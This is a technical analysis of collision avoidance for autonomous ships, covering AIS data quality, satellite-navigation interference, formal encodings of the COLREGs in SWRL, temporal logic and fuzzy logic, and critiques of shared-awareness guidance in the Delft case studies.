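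Song next trained a classifier to recognise the preference in a new encounter. It matched the assigned group in 92% of the training cases and 85% of the validation cases. A second network used the preference and five minutes of past movement to predict both ships' paths. Song compared it with four simpler networks by the share of variation in the paths that each explained:

| Prediction | Song's network | Best simpler network |
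|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes ahead | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| 15 minutes ahead | 89.4% | 88.7% |
| 20 minutes ahead | 85.2% | 75.4% |

The advantage appears mainly at 20 minutes. Song trained the predictor on 1,269 pairs and tested it on the other 318, but had formed the four groups from all 1,587 pairs, so the test was not fully independent. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the preferences, because none of the simpler networks was the same design without them.

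High percentages can hide errors that matter at sea. Song reports the average errors in normalised units. The study area extends about 20 nautical miles from north to south. If positions were scaled from 0 to 1 across it, the average error of 0.039 at 15 minutes would be about 0.8 nautical miles in that direction, three times the passing distance in the earlier two-ship example. Such a prediction could warn of a possible turn but could not show that a close pass was safe.

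Song also uses the prediction to guide the autonomous ship, so that it moves as a crewed ship probably would. If the predicted path brings a risk of collision, the planner from the earlier chapter adjusts it. In a simulated encounter with a one-metre model tug, this increased the smallest DCPA from about 22 to 25 metres. Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing collision avoidance in mixed waterborne transport*, argue that crews are less likely to misread an autonomous ship that behaves in a familiar way. This is plausible, but no crew took part in the simulation.

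Song acknowledges that human habits may include poor decisions and that the study covered only one port, considered two ships at a time and left out wind and current. A learned preference also describes what ships have tended to do in similar situations, not what a particular ship intends to do. A shared layer should therefore label inferred routes as estimates and replace them when the ship sends its own.

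### Old, missing and conflicting reports

A position starts to go out of date as soon as a ship sends it. A ship at 10 knots covers half a nautical mile in three minutes, so a display using a three-minute-old report shows the ship that far from its true position unless the software projects the position forward. Projection removes this error if the ship has held its course and speed. If the ship turned 30 degrees just after the report, the projected position is wrong by about 0.26 nautical miles.

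Time stamps make projection possible, but those in AIS are incomplete. A standard position report gives only the second within the minute, so a report from 12:00:20 has the same stamp as one from 12:03:20. This matters little when a nearby ship receives the message directly, but a shore station that stores or forwards the report should add the full date and time of reception.

An old route can be more misleading than an old position because it looks like a forecast. Each route should include the time the crew or software last confirmed it, and a new version should cancel the old one. If a ship leaves its route to avoid traffic, its software should report this at once, even if a new route isn't ready.

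Missing reports are harder to notice, because an area that looks empty on an AIS display may contain a vessel that is not transmitting. Ships and shore stations should therefore also share radar tracks that have no matching AIS report, and state which areas their radars cover. Otherwise, a receiver cannot tell whether radar detected nothing in an area or did not cover it.

Some apparent conflicts are only differences in timing. If two stations report the same 10-knot ship one minute apart, their positions will differ by about 300 metres, and a careless program may display two ships. The software should project both reports to the same moment before comparing them. It can then judge the remaining difference against the combined error of the two sources:

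σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

If two position reports have typical errors of 10 and 50 metres, their combined error is about 51 metres. A remaining difference of 300 metres is nearly six times larger, so the shared layer must determine which explanation fits the conflicting reports. This test requires each sender to attach a confidence value to its position. AIS provides only a crude one, a flag that shows whether the expected error is more than 10 metres.

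### Jammed and falsified positions

Interference with satellite navigation can affect many ships at once. Jamming overpowers the satellite signals, so a ship's receiver may lose its position. Spoofing imitates the signals and makes the receiver calculate a false position, which the ship then broadcasts as if it were correct. Someone can also transmit false AIS messages directly, for a real ship or an invented one.

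Two accidents in 2025 drew attention to these risks. In May, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah, and the maritime analytics company Windward suspected GPS jamming. In June, the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided in the Gulf of Oman during a period of widespread interference with ships' navigation signals. Citing preliminary information, the energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships, and interference has not been established as a cause.

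MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* reports that VDES adds authentication to reduce the risk of spoofing. Authentication can show that a message came from the ship named in it, which would help against invented ships and impersonation of real ones. But if the ship's own receiver is using spoofed satellite signals, its authenticated messages will still give the wrong position.

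Radar provides an independent check on AIS positions. Suppose AIS places a ship 2 nautical miles away on the port bow, but radar finds nothing there and shows an unidentified echo 3 miles away to starboard. The software should warn the operator and assess the immediate collision risk from the radar echo, but keep the AIS track because the radar may have missed a small vessel.

The error may also be in own ship's position. If all the AIS tracks around a ship appear shifted by the same distance and direction from their radar echoes, the ship's own receiver is the most likely cause. The ship can test this by measuring radar ranges to a charted headland or pier. It can still judge collision risk from the relative motion of radar echoes, but its reports to others should carry a low confidence value until it has corrected its position. A shared layer could also look for simultaneous jumps in the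 positions of many ships, which would suggest interference across the area.

### Running the ship's software ashore

If the link to the ship fails, the remote operator's camera and radar images can go blank. Porathe proposes running a copy of the ship's decision system continuously in the remote operations centre. The copy would receive the same information as the original from the ship's sensors, AIS, the VTS and the operators, so it should make the same decisions. After the link failed, it might still receive some AIS reports through coastal stations or other vessels.

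In Porathe's examples, a ship that lost contact in an empty ocean might continue on its course, while one in the English Channel might leave the traffic lane and stop. The ship's system would decide this alone. The copy could help the operator warn a VTS or nearby ships about the probable manoeuvre, but the operator should make clear that the prediction came from a simulation.

Porathe did not test the proposal. Since the copy would gradually diverge from events at sea, the display should show the time since the last contact and a widening area where the ship might be. When the link returned, the software could compare the copy's predictions with what the ship had done, so the operator would know at once which parts of the picture to correct.

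Negotiation between ships would make it harder to keep an accurate copy ashore. In the six-ship simulation by Tran and colleagues, two ships had equal priority, and which of them gave way depended on whether the ships exchanged updates synchronously or asynchronously. A copy that missed one message, or received two in a different order, could therefore show the operator the wrong ship giving way.

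## Turning the collision rules into conditions a computer can check

Two ships with identical data can still disagree about which must give way, because the COLREGs define some encounters by an angle but leave others to the officer's judgement. A programmer has to replace that judgement with a number. *Formal specification of COLREG steering and sailing rules* (Austel, Wetzig and Westphal, 2026) describes the rules as changing from instructions for experienced people into technical requirements for automated systems.

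### Sorting encounters by angle

Most programs classify an encounter from two angles. The relative bearing is the target's direction from own ship's bow, and the course difference shows which way the target is heading compared with own ship. In the earlier two-ship example, the target is 37 degrees off own ship's starboard bow and own ship is 53 degrees off the target's port bow, so the encounter is a crossing.

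Overtaking is the easiest case because Rule 13 specifies an angle. A ship is overtaking if it comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees abaft (behind) the other ship's beam, a line pointing straight out from its side. That limit is 112.5 degrees from the other ship's bow, on either side.

Rule 14 describes head-on encounters as meetings on "reciprocal or nearly reciprocal courses" but gives no angle. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17* (Eriksen, Bitar and colleagues, 2019) reports that court decisions point to about 6 degrees either side of exactly opposite courses. Their program uses 22.5 degrees to make the classification more robust. Krasowski and Althoff write in *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules* that researchers usually choose 5 or 10 degrees.

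The choice matters when the courses are close to opposite. Suppose ships A and B have the same speed and are on a collision course. A is heading 000 degrees and B 188 degrees, which is 8 degrees off opposite. B is then 4 degrees off A's starboard bow, and A is 4 degrees off B's port bow. If a program applies its limit to the courses and treats every other meeting from ahead as a crossing, the result is:

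| Head-on limit | Type of encounter | Ship A | Ship B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 degrees | Crossing | Gives way, normally by turning to starboard | Holds course and speed |
| 10 degrees | Head-on | Turns to starboard | Turns to starboard |

If A uses 10 degrees and B uses 6, A turns and expects B to turn too, but B holds its course. A's turn may then be too small, because A planned for B to provide part of the passing distance. If the limits are reversed, both ships turn to starboard and move apart. The rules tolerate this mismatch fairly well because A turns to starboard in every case, but A cannot predict B's behaviour without knowing B's limit.

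Krasowski and Althoff's definitions can leave the same encounter unclassified because they apply the limit to the bearing as well as to the courses. With a limit of 5 degrees, B is too close to A's bow for a crossing, but the courses are too far from opposite for a head-on encounter. Neither ship then has a duty to turn until a separate condition on safe distance takes effect. With a limit of 10 degrees, the encounter is head-on for both ships.

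Two ships that use the same limit could still classify an encounter differently. With the 5-degree course error that the IMO radar standard allows, a course that is 8 degrees off opposite could appear to be anywhere from 3 to 13 degrees off. Rule 14 requires human officers to assume that an encounter is head-on if they are in any doubt. A wide limit like the one Eriksen and colleagues use has a similar effect, but a ship meeting another at 20 degrees off opposite may then turn when it should stand on.

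A program that classifies the encounter afresh at every moment can change its classification partway through. Eriksen and colleagues prevent this with a state machine, a program that keeps track of whether each target's state is safe, overtaking, head-on, give-way, stand-on or emergency. The program enters an encounter state when DCPA and TCPA fall within set limits, and leaves it only when they pass a second set. It must return to "safe" before it can enter another state. This stops a noisy track from switching the ship's role back and forth. It also suits Rule 13, which fixes the overtaking ship's role in a similar way. However, it delays the move from give-way to emergency, which the researchers acknowledge needs further work.

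### Rule 15 as an if-then rule

Once the program classifies the encounter, it needs the rule in a form it can apply. Rule 15, on crossing, shows how the available methods differ.

Song wrote the rules in SWRL, the if-then language used with the knowledge map. The table of translations covers Rules 11 and 13 to 16 and parts of Rules 17 and 18. With shorter names, the entry for Rule 15 amounts to:

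autonomous(A) ∧ nearby(B) ∧ collision_risk(A, B) ∧ in_sight(A, B) ∧ crossing(A, B) → role(A, give-way) ∧ action(A, starboard turn)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow separates the conditions from the conclusions. A navigator could check this line without knowing how to program. But the line can't express how long the crossing must last or when the turn must be complete. A separate entry for Rule 16 adds the label "early" to the give-way ship's action, and ordinary code has to turn that label into a distance.

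Exceptions are harder to encode. Song splits Rule 17 into one entry for holding course and speed and another for acting when the give-way ship does not. The second entry repeats all the conditions of the first and adds that the other ship is keeping its course and speed. The first therefore applies whenever the second does, and the reasoner recommends both holding course and turning to starboard. Other code can choose between the entries by their labels, "early" and "imminent", but the exception is then handled outside the SWRL rules.

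The printed table also contains two mismatches. The entry for Rule 13 concludes that the ship should obey Rule 14. The entry for Rule 15 assigns the role "should_give_way", but Rule 16 tests for "give_way". A reasoner would treat these as different roles, so a crossing would never trigger the duty to act early.

### Rule 15 in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. *Towards Safe Navigation by Formalizing Navigation Rules*, from the University of Bremen, had already proposed a language for the COLREGs that combined space and time in 2013. Krasowski and Althoff's version has become a common starting point for later work. They wrote Rule 15, together with Rules 11 and 16, as:

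G((¬crossing ∧ G[Δt, t₁] crossing) ⇒ (F[0, t₁ + t₂] manoeuvre ∧ F[t₁, t₁ + 2t₂] ¬crossing))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G(…) | The statement in brackets holds at every moment |
| ¬ | Not |
| crossing | A collision is possible, the target is to starboard and it is heading towards own ship's left |
| G[Δt, t₁] | At every step from the next one until the reaction time t₁ has passed |
| ⇒ | If the left side is true, the right side must be true as well |
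| F[a, b] | At least once between times a and b |
| t₂ | The time allowed for the manoeuvre |
| manoeuvre | Own ship has turned far enough to starboard since the crossing began, and the crossing still exists |

Suppose the reaction time is one minute and the manoeuvre time is three minutes. There is no crossing at 12:00, but one begins at the next time step and still exists at 12:01. The ship must then complete a large enough turn to starboard by 12:04, and the crossing must end between 12:01 and 12:07. Krasowski and Althoff ran their formulas on AIS data from more than 1,200 vessels in three coastal areas of the United States.

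The formula is stricter than the rule. A give-way ship that stopped to let the other pass would comply with the COLREGs but violate the formula, which accepts only a turn to starboard. Even a proper turn could fail at long range, because the first few degrees may remove the risk of collision and end the crossing situation before the turn is large enough to count.

Requiring a crossing to persist prevents a brief error in the track from creating a duty, and *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) keeps this condition. But the condition can also cancel a real duty. If noise makes the crossing disappear from the data every 40 seconds, a one-minute reaction time never runs out, and the formula never requires the ship to turn.

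Temporal logic can also express "until". Krasowski and Althoff's formula for the stand-on ship is:

G(keep ⇒ (no_turning U ¬keep))

Here "keep" means that own ship has the stand-on role, and U means "until". The ship must not turn until it no longer has that role. This condition leaves out the part of Rule 17 that permits, and later requires, the stand-on ship to act. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024), by the same researchers, revises the earlier version. It adds an emergency rule and ranks the rules by priority, so an exception becomes a higher-ranking rule that overrides a lower one.

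In *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*, Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2025) point out a problem with the ranking. Because the stand-on rule comes last, a ship that is standing on must give way as soon as the other ship's movements make the encounter look like a crossing. For example, if a faster ship comes up from behind on the starboard side and then edges to port, it looks to the slower ship like a vessel crossing from starboard, and the slower ship would have to give way. Rule 13 forbids this exchange of roles. Eriksen and colleagues' state machine would handle the case better because it keeps a record of how the encounter began.

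Pedersen and colleagues, who work at the classification society DNV, use signal temporal logic, which works with measured quantities and gives a score instead of true or false. A positive score means the ship has met the condition, and a score just above zero means it nearly failed. *pacSTL* (2025) calculates a range of possible scores, with a stated probability that the range is correct. The researchers tested it in simulation and on scale-model vessels. In an encounter like the one between A and B, if the range includes both negative and positive scores, the data are too uncertain to show whether the ship is complying, and the software can report that doubt to an operator. *Staying on Spec* (2026) applies temporal-logic rules to real-time monitoring under uncertainty.

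### Rule 15 in fuzzy logic

Song mentions fuzzy logic as another way to interpret the COLREGs. In fuzzy logic, a statement can be partly true, with a truth value between 0 and 1. A programmer might decide that an encounter is fully head-on up to 5 degrees off opposite and not head-on at all beyond 15, with the truth value falling evenly in between, so that the category doesn't change suddenly at 6 or 10 degrees. At 8 degrees, the encounter between A and B would be 0.7 head-on and 0.3 crossing.

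Rule 15 might become "If the target is to starboard, the passing distance is small and the time is short, turn well to starboard." The program rates how true each condition is from 0 to 1 and commonly uses the lowest value as the strength of the whole rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "short" has a value of 1 up to 6 minutes and falls linearly to 0 at 18, that the other two conditions are fully true, and that a full-strength turn is 40 degrees. The program then recommends 20 degrees when TCPA is 12 minutes and 30 degrees when it is 9. A ship that continuously followed recommendations like these would turn in small steps, which Rule 8 discourages. The program would therefore also need a minimum turn, which reintroduces a fixed limit.

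Blending also works badly where the COLREGs require a clear choice. Ship B should turn to starboard if the encounter is head-on, but hold its course if it is a crossing. If the head-on turn is 30 degrees, weighting the turn by 0.7 and holding course by 0.3 gives a turn of 21 degrees. B would then neither hold its course nor make the full turn that A might expect.

| | SWRL | Temporal logic | Fuzzy logic |
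|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Only through labels or added time data | Deadlines, persistence and "until" | "Soon" as a matter of degree, but no order of events |
| Vagueness | Fixed categories | Fixed limits, with a score for the margin in some versions | Gradual categories, whose shape the programmer chooses |
| Exceptions | Needs other code to withdraw a conclusion | Extra conditions or ranked rules | Competing rules blend unless other code selects one |

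SWRL is convenient for defining vessel types and roles that several organisations need to share. Temporal logic is the best of the three for checking what a ship did, because Rules 13, 16 and 17 depend on the order of events. Fuzzy logic is better suited to estimating how urgent a situation is than to assigning legal roles.

None of these methods steers the ship by itself. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan et al., 2026) puts the classification directly into the planner. If the rules require a manoeuvre to starboard, the planner draws a line through the possible combinations of course and speed and rejects everything on the wrong side. This is fast to calculate, but the planner applies the restriction just as strictly when the classification is wrong.

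### Three distances for Rule 17

Rule 17 depends on two facts that no sensor measures directly: whether the give-way ship is doing enough, and whether it can still prevent a collision alone. Song replaces both with distances:

- Proactive distance, 5 hull lengths: a give-way ship takes avoiding action, while a stand-on ship holds its course and speed.
- Defensive distance, 3 hull lengths: a stand-on ship acts if the danger remains.
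- Collision distance, 1 hull length: the simulation counts the ships as having collided.

The scheme is easy to understand and gives the give-way ship the first chance to act. But the stand-on ship switches from holding course to acting at a single point, so the scheme does not separate when that ship "may" act from when it "must". It also takes no account of speed. For a 200-metre ship, 5 lengths is 1,000 metres and 3 lengths is 600. At 15.6 knots, the closing speed in the earlier two-ship example, ships on a collision course would have about two minutes left at 1,000 metres and 75 seconds at 600. That is very late for a large ship, although the distances may suit the small model that Song simulated.

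Pedersen and colleagues base their limits on time and set separate limits for the two parts of Rule 17. In their example, a stand-on ship may manoeuvre when the target is 7 minutes from collision and must do so at 5 minutes. The target should never come within 2 minutes. At 15.6 knots, these limits correspond to 1.8, 1.3 and 0.5 nautical miles. A ship approaching slowly from astern could be very close and still be more than 7 minutes from collision, so they add minimum distances for such cases. They present all these values as examples to adjust for the ship and the location.

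### A branch the program cannot reach

Song's Algorithm 3-2 turns the three distances into a series of tests. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. If the distance is less than 1 length, report an imminent collision.
2. Otherwise, if it is less than 5 lengths, a give-way ship takes evasive action and a stand-on ship holds its course and speed.
3. Otherwise, if it is less than 3 lengths, a stand-on ship acts independently if DCPA and TCPA are below their limits. In all other cases, the ship holds its course and speed.
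4. Otherwise, check DCPA and TCPA and continue monitoring.

A program reaches step 3 only if the distance is at least 5 lengths, but step 3 applies only below 3 lengths. No distance satisfies both conditions. Following the algorithm for a few distances makes the effect clear:

| Distance | Give-way ship | Stand-on ship as printed | Stand-on ship as described in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 lengths | Monitors | Monitors | Monitors |
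| 4 lengths | Takes evasive action | Holds course and speed | Holds course and speed |
| 2.5 lengths | Takes evasive action | Holds course and speed | Acts if the danger remains |

The printed version would have the stand-on ship hold its course until the collision. Yet Song reports that in the simulated crossings from port, the autonomous ship held its course at first and then turned to starboard at the defensive distance. The program that ran may have tested the distances in a different order from the printed version. The planner's separate penalty for coming too close to obstacles may also have caused the turn. The reported tracks don't show which instruction made the ship turn.

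Swapping steps 2 and 3 would fix this error but create another. A give-way ship at 2.5 lengths would then reach the 3-length test first. Because it is not a stand-on ship, it would fall under "all other cases" and hold its course and speed when it most needs to turn. The procedure must check the ship's role before the distance, or repeat the give-way action inside the 3-length test.

A reviewer could find both errors without a simulator. For each limit in a rule, the reviewer picks a value on each side, combines both values with each role and writes down the correct action before looking at the code. Two roles and four distances make only eight cases. Automatic tools can also search for branches that no input can reach. Simulations should record which branch produced each action, because the wrong branch can produce the right action and make a faulty rule appear to work.

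Rules written in formal notation still need such checks. Krasowski and Althoff explain that a collision counts as possible only if it could happen within a chosen time, but the inequality in their printed formula is reversed. Testing the formula on one near and one distant target reveals the mistake. With a limit of 20 minutes and a closing speed of 15 knots, it counts a target 8 nautical miles away, which is 32 minutes off, as a possible collision and excludes one 4 miles away, which is 16 minutes off.

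A second encoding of the rules by different people is a further check. Pedersen and colleagues wrote their formulas to test collision-avoidance systems from outside, so an error in a ship's own version of Rule 17 would not automatically appear in the test. The two teams could still misread the COLREGs in the same way, so an experienced navigator should review the test's expected answers.

### Rules that resist encoding

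Some terms in the rules have no single correct numerical value. Pedersen and colleagues list "safe speed", "ample time", "readily apparent" and "safe distance" among the ambiguous terms. For "ample time", they draw a region around each ship that grows with the ship's speed, extend the region's length by a factor such as four, and require that the two ships' regions never overlap. This condition is testable, but it measures space instead of time, and another engineer could defend a different factor.

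Definitions of "safe speed", for example, can differ widely. Krasowski and Althoff, who assume open sea and light traffic, accept any speed from zero to the ship's usual maximum. Pedersen and colleagues lower the maximum as visibility worsens, traffic becomes more complex or the shore gets closer. A ship at full speed in dense traffic could therefore comply under the first definition but not the second. Anyone who reports that a ship complied with the COLREGs should also publish the limits used to check it.

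Good seamanship is harder to specify because it includes situations that no written rule covers. Margat and Stadermann cite a legal standard based on the average good master and crew, which doesn't require extraordinary ability. A court can apply that standard after an accident, but a program has to choose an action before one. One group of researchers reduced good seamanship to lowering the risk of collision and acting early and appropriately. This definition is measurable but omits much of what seafarers mean by the term. Margat and Stadermann also consider software that learns from experienced seafarers, alone or combined with fixed rules. Its decisions would be hard to trace, and someone would first have to decide which seafarers it should learn from.

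Restricted visibility is another gap. Song's SWRL entries for head-on, overtaking and crossing encounters apply only to ships in sight of one another, and Krasowski and Althoff assume good visibility. Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, build on the same temporal-logic rules and make the same assumption. Parts of Rule 19 would be easy to encode, such as the advice against turning to port for a ship ahead. Deciding when the rule begins to apply is harder. Under the COLREGs, ships are in sight of one another only if one can observe the other visually, so a clear radar echo is not enough. In patchy fog, an autonomous ship with a good camera might apply the crossing rule while the officer on the other ship, seeing nothing, applies Rule 19.

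At night, applying the rules depends partly on reading ships' lights. An officer recognises overtaking by the sternlight and a head-on encounter by masthead lights in line. Other lights identify vessels that are fishing or unable to manoeuvre, which can change who gives way. Margat and Stadermann explain that when a ship rolls, a camera system may detect one moving light as several. Flashing lights are also difficult, because the software has to track them long enough to recognise the rhythm. Some buoys, for example, flash twice and then once, and a program might register these flashes as separate objects. Comparing the lights with AIS and charts would catch some errors, but not those involving a vessel that appears on neither.

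Sound signals are easier to send than to interpret. A program can sound one short blast whenever it turns to starboard for a ship in sight. To use another ship's signal, it must pick out the blast from wind and engine noise, estimate its direction and match it to a vessel. At least five short, rapid blasts mean that a ship does not understand another's intentions or doubts that the other is doing enough to avoid a collision. An autonomous ship needs a way to measure its own uncertainty before it can give this signal properly. In fog, a ship that hears another's signal from ahead must normally slow to the minimum speed at which it can hold its course, unless it has established that there is no risk of collision. An autonomous ship needs working microphones to apply this rule.

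## Detecting disagreement and issuing guidance

A program that encodes the COLREGs assesses an encounter from one set of data, whereas a shared layer receives several sets, from ships and from people ashore, which may conflict. The layer has to put the data in common terms, find the contradictions, work out which belief or plan should change, and send a message to the ship concerned.

### Putting the pictures in common terms

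Each party describes the traffic from its own position. An autonomous ship's software might report a plan to overtake "target 4", while target 4's captain thinks of "the ship astern" and a VTS operator sees two labelled echoes. Before comparing these descriptions, the layer has to establish that they refer to the same two ships, convert relative directions into positions and project everything to the same moment.

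The parties also need the same vocabulary. *Resolving Legal Ambiguities for Safe MASS Navigation* (Verma, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) encodes the COLREGs as logic rules for a single autonomous ship and works through three scenarios. Its narrow-channel rule tests whether a ship's waterway is "narrow", but the facts listed for the first scenario describe the ship as "in channel". The software treats these as unrelated labels, although a person would read them as the same thing, so the rule would not apply. The paper's worked explanation nevertheless applies it.

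The layer must also record the source of each belief. An ontology would normally state that nothing can be both a ship and a fixed structure. If the layer stored two plain facts about the lights near the Sture terminal, "this is a platform" from the frigate and "this is a tanker" from AIS, they would contradict each other under that rule. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the reasoner's conclusions would be worthless. The layer can avoid this by storing "the frigate's officers believe this is a platform" and "AIS reports a tanker" instead. Both statements can be true at once, and a further rule can flag the difference.

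### Facts, rules and intentions

| Disagreement about | Example | What reveals it | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | One party sees a platform, another a tanker | Different values for one object, or an object missing from one picture | More observations |
| The applicable rule | One ship applies the crossing rule, the other the narrow-channel rule | Roles that do not fit together, derived from the same facts | The text of the rules and court decisions |
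| Intentions | One ship plans to overtake, the other expects it to stay behind | A plan that differs from another party's expectation, or two plans that bring ships too close | Asking the ships, or changing a plan |

Disagreements about rules can persist even with perfect information. In 2015 the container ship Ever Smart, leaving Jebel Ali in the United Arab Emirates through a narrow channel, collided with the tanker Alexandra 1, which was waiting outside to enter. Two lower courts held that the crossing rules, which would have required the Ever Smart to give way, did not apply between a ship in a channel and another approaching to enter it. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that they did apply, because the tanker was not yet on its final approach to the channel. A shared layer programmed to follow the lower courts' view would have assigned the wrong roles even with perfect radar data.

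Such disagreements also occur at sea. *Dynamic Semantic World Models and Increased Situational Awareness*, an article on automated inland shipping, cites research listing misinterpretation of the COLREGs among the main causes of collisions involving human error, along with late action and poor communication between officers. Better maps could remove some of the ambiguity about how the rules apply. *Perform assessment of COLREGs onboard a maritime autonomous surface ship* adds the geometry of narrow channels and traffic separation schemes (systems of one-way lanes) to a machine-readable set of rules. If ships and the VTS used the same geometry, they would at least agree on where Rule 9 applies.

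The layer should compare facts first, then roles, then plans, because correcting a fact may also resolve disagreements about roles and plans. It probably would have done so on the frigate.

The layer should also resolve each kind of disagreement differently. When parties disagree about facts, the belief with the best evidence should prevail. A majority vote is unreliable, since three parties may all be repeating one AIS report. When they disagree about rules, the layer should follow the text and the courts. Where these leave doubt, it can recommend an action that satisfies both readings, such as slowing down before any risk of collision develops. When they disagree about intentions, the give-way ship should normally change its plan, because Rule 17 requires the other ship to keep its course and speed. But if the give-way ship's plan is lawful and safe, telling the other captain about it may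 be enough.

### The first Delft case: overtaking in a narrow channel

The two cases in the Delft paper are written illustrations, with no ship speeds, distances or simulation. Song and colleagues call for more concrete modelling and real-world testing. Song's later thesis developed the ship's own awareness, human-like navigation and trust, but not the shared layer. *Integrating rule awareness and semantic reasoning in collision-free vessel path planning* (2026), also from Delft, is again about guiding autonomous vessels.

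In the first case, an autonomous ship is preparing to overtake a crewed ship in a narrow channel. Its software applies Rule 13 and calculates that it can pass safely. The crewed ship's captain knows about the plan but believes that Rule 9 forbids overtaking in a narrow channel, and so expects the autonomous ship to hold its course and speed. A VTS operator watching both ships accepts that the manoeuvre is technically safe but, like the captain, believes that it breaks Rule 9.

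The paper uses SWRL to detect the inconsistency and generate the guidance. In words, the reasoning amounts to this:

- If an autonomous ship plans to overtake a crewed ship,
- and both are in a narrow channel,
- and the crewed ship's captain expects the other to hold its course and speed,
- and the VTS operator's picture includes a rule against overtaking there,
- then the pictures are inconsistent, and the autonomous ship should maintain its course and speed and not overtake.

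The fourth condition misstates the COLREGs. Neither the international rules nor the American ones, printed side by side in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*, ban overtaking in a narrow channel. International Rule 9(e) applies when the ship ahead must act to let the other pass. The overtaking ship must then signal its intention with two prolonged blasts, followed by one short blast to pass on the other's starboard side or two short blasts to pass on its port side. If the ship ahead agrees, it sounds one prolonged, one short, one prolonged and one short blast, and makes room. If in doubt, it may sound at least five short, rapid blasts. The overtaking ship must keep clear throughout under Rule 13.

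International Rule 9(e) requires the overtaking signal only when the ship ahead must act to make room. The American inland rule requires it whenever one power-driven vessel intends to overtake another in a narrow channel. A layer that covered both a port and its approaches would therefore need both texts and the line on the chart where one replaces the other.

The autonomous ship was thus the only party that had not misread Rule 9, yet it was told to change its plan. Song and colleagues present the operator's reading as correct, but their example unintentionally shows that when an operator is mistaken, their framework's layer passes the mistake on as guidance.

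The advice not to overtake could still be right for another reason. Rule 1 allows authorities to make special rules for harbours and channels, and a local rule might ban overtaking. A VTS might also want the ships to stay in line because of traffic ahead. The message should then cite the local rule or the traffic. In Verma and colleagues' third scenario, the ship gives up overtaking and slows down because another vessel is approaching from starboard and the channel leaves too little room to keep clear of both.

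The instruction in the Delft case also contradicts itself. A ship about to overtake is faster than the ship ahead, so it cannot keep its course and speed for long without passing or hitting that ship. At 12 knots, it would catch up with a ship half a nautical mile ahead doing 8 knots in seven and a half minutes. The layer should have told the faster ship to slow down.

An error about Rule 9 in a shared layer would reach every ship it advises in every narrow channel, whereas an officer's misreading affects only one ship and its neighbours. Faster ships would bunch up behind slower ones without asking to pass, even when the slower ships' captains would have agreed. Comparing the ships' pictures of the situation would not expose the error, because ships that followed the guidance would all appear to agree. Someone has to check the layer's rules against the text of the regulations before the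 layer goes into service, and every message should cite the exact paragraph so that a navigator on board can check the guidance too.

### The second Delft case: a sailing vessel and a third ship

The second case is set in a busy port area. An autonomous ship is about to cross paths with a sailing vessel, and Rule 18 requires power-driven ships to keep clear of sailing vessels. The autonomous ship plans to turn to port, and the sailing vessel's captain expects it to give way. Neither is "fully aware" of a third ship farther away, because both are focused on their immediate surroundings. The VTS operator sees that the turn would bring the autonomous ship dangerously close to the third ship, and knows it would be better for the autonomous ship to slow down, let the sailing vessel cross and then continue.

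The rule for this case is roughly that if an autonomous ship plans to turn to give way to a sailing vessel, but the VTS operator's picture shows that the turn would bring it too close to another ship, the autonomous ship should slow down and let the sailing vessel cross first.

In this encounter, one ship plans to give way and the other expects it to, so comparing only their two pictures would reveal no contradiction. The contradiction appears only when the layer adds the operator's picture, which makes this case a stronger argument for a shared layer than the first.

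The paper gives no positions, but an invented example shows how the advice could work. The autonomous ship is heading north at 10 knots. The sailing vessel is half a nautical mile to the west and one mile to the north, heading east at 5 knots, so the two would collide in six minutes. The third ship is 0.8 miles to the west and 2.8 miles to the north, heading south at 10 knots. If the autonomous ship could change course or speed instantly, the passing distances in nautical miles would be:

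| Action | From the sailing vessel | From the third ship |
|---|---|---|
| Hold course and speed | 0 | 0.80 |
| Turn 30 degrees to port | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Slow to 5 knots | 0.35 | 0.80 |

Turning takes the ship safely behind the sailing vessel but brings it to a point about 90 metres from the third ship. Slowing down takes it slightly closer to the sailing vessel but does not change the encounter with the third ship. The COLREGs support slowing down. Rule 8(c) recommends a change of course alone only if it does not result in another close-quarters situation, and Rule 8(e) requires a ship to slow down or stop if necessary to avoid a collision or gain time.

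But the autonomous ship should not have needed a VTS operator to find the third ship. Rule 5 requires a full appraisal by all available means, and Rule 7 requires proper use of radar, including long-range scanning. In the example, the third ship is 2.9 miles away, where a radar that meets the IMO standard should detect even a ten-metre boat in clear conditions. People miss distant ships when they concentrate on near ones, but software that tracks many targets at once should not, unless its designers made it ignore distant vessels or a headland hid the third ship from its sensors. If the autonomous ship could have detected the third ship and did not take it into account, its lookout failed first, and the layer only made up for that failure.

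The most useful first message the layer can send is the missing fact, "ship 2.9 miles to the north-north-west, heading south at 10 knots", because the autonomous ship can then recalculate its manoeuvre and watch the third ship afterwards. An instruction to slow down solves only the immediate problem. The layer should also report the missed ship to the vessel's operator ashore, who can look for a faulty sensor or a badly chosen filter. Otherwise the shared layer could conceal a poor lookout until the link fails.

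The paper's use of Rule 18 is also incomplete. The rule begins "Except where Rules 9, 10, and 13 otherwise require", and Rule 9(b) forbids a sailing vessel from impeding a ship that can safely navigate only within a narrow channel. This could easily apply in a port area, in which case the sailing vessel should have acted early to leave enough room. The autonomous ship still could not simply carry on, because under Rule 8(f) it remains bound by the other rules once there is a risk of collision. The layer therefore needs information on whether the autonomous ship can leave the channel, which the case does not include.

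### What the logic cannot express

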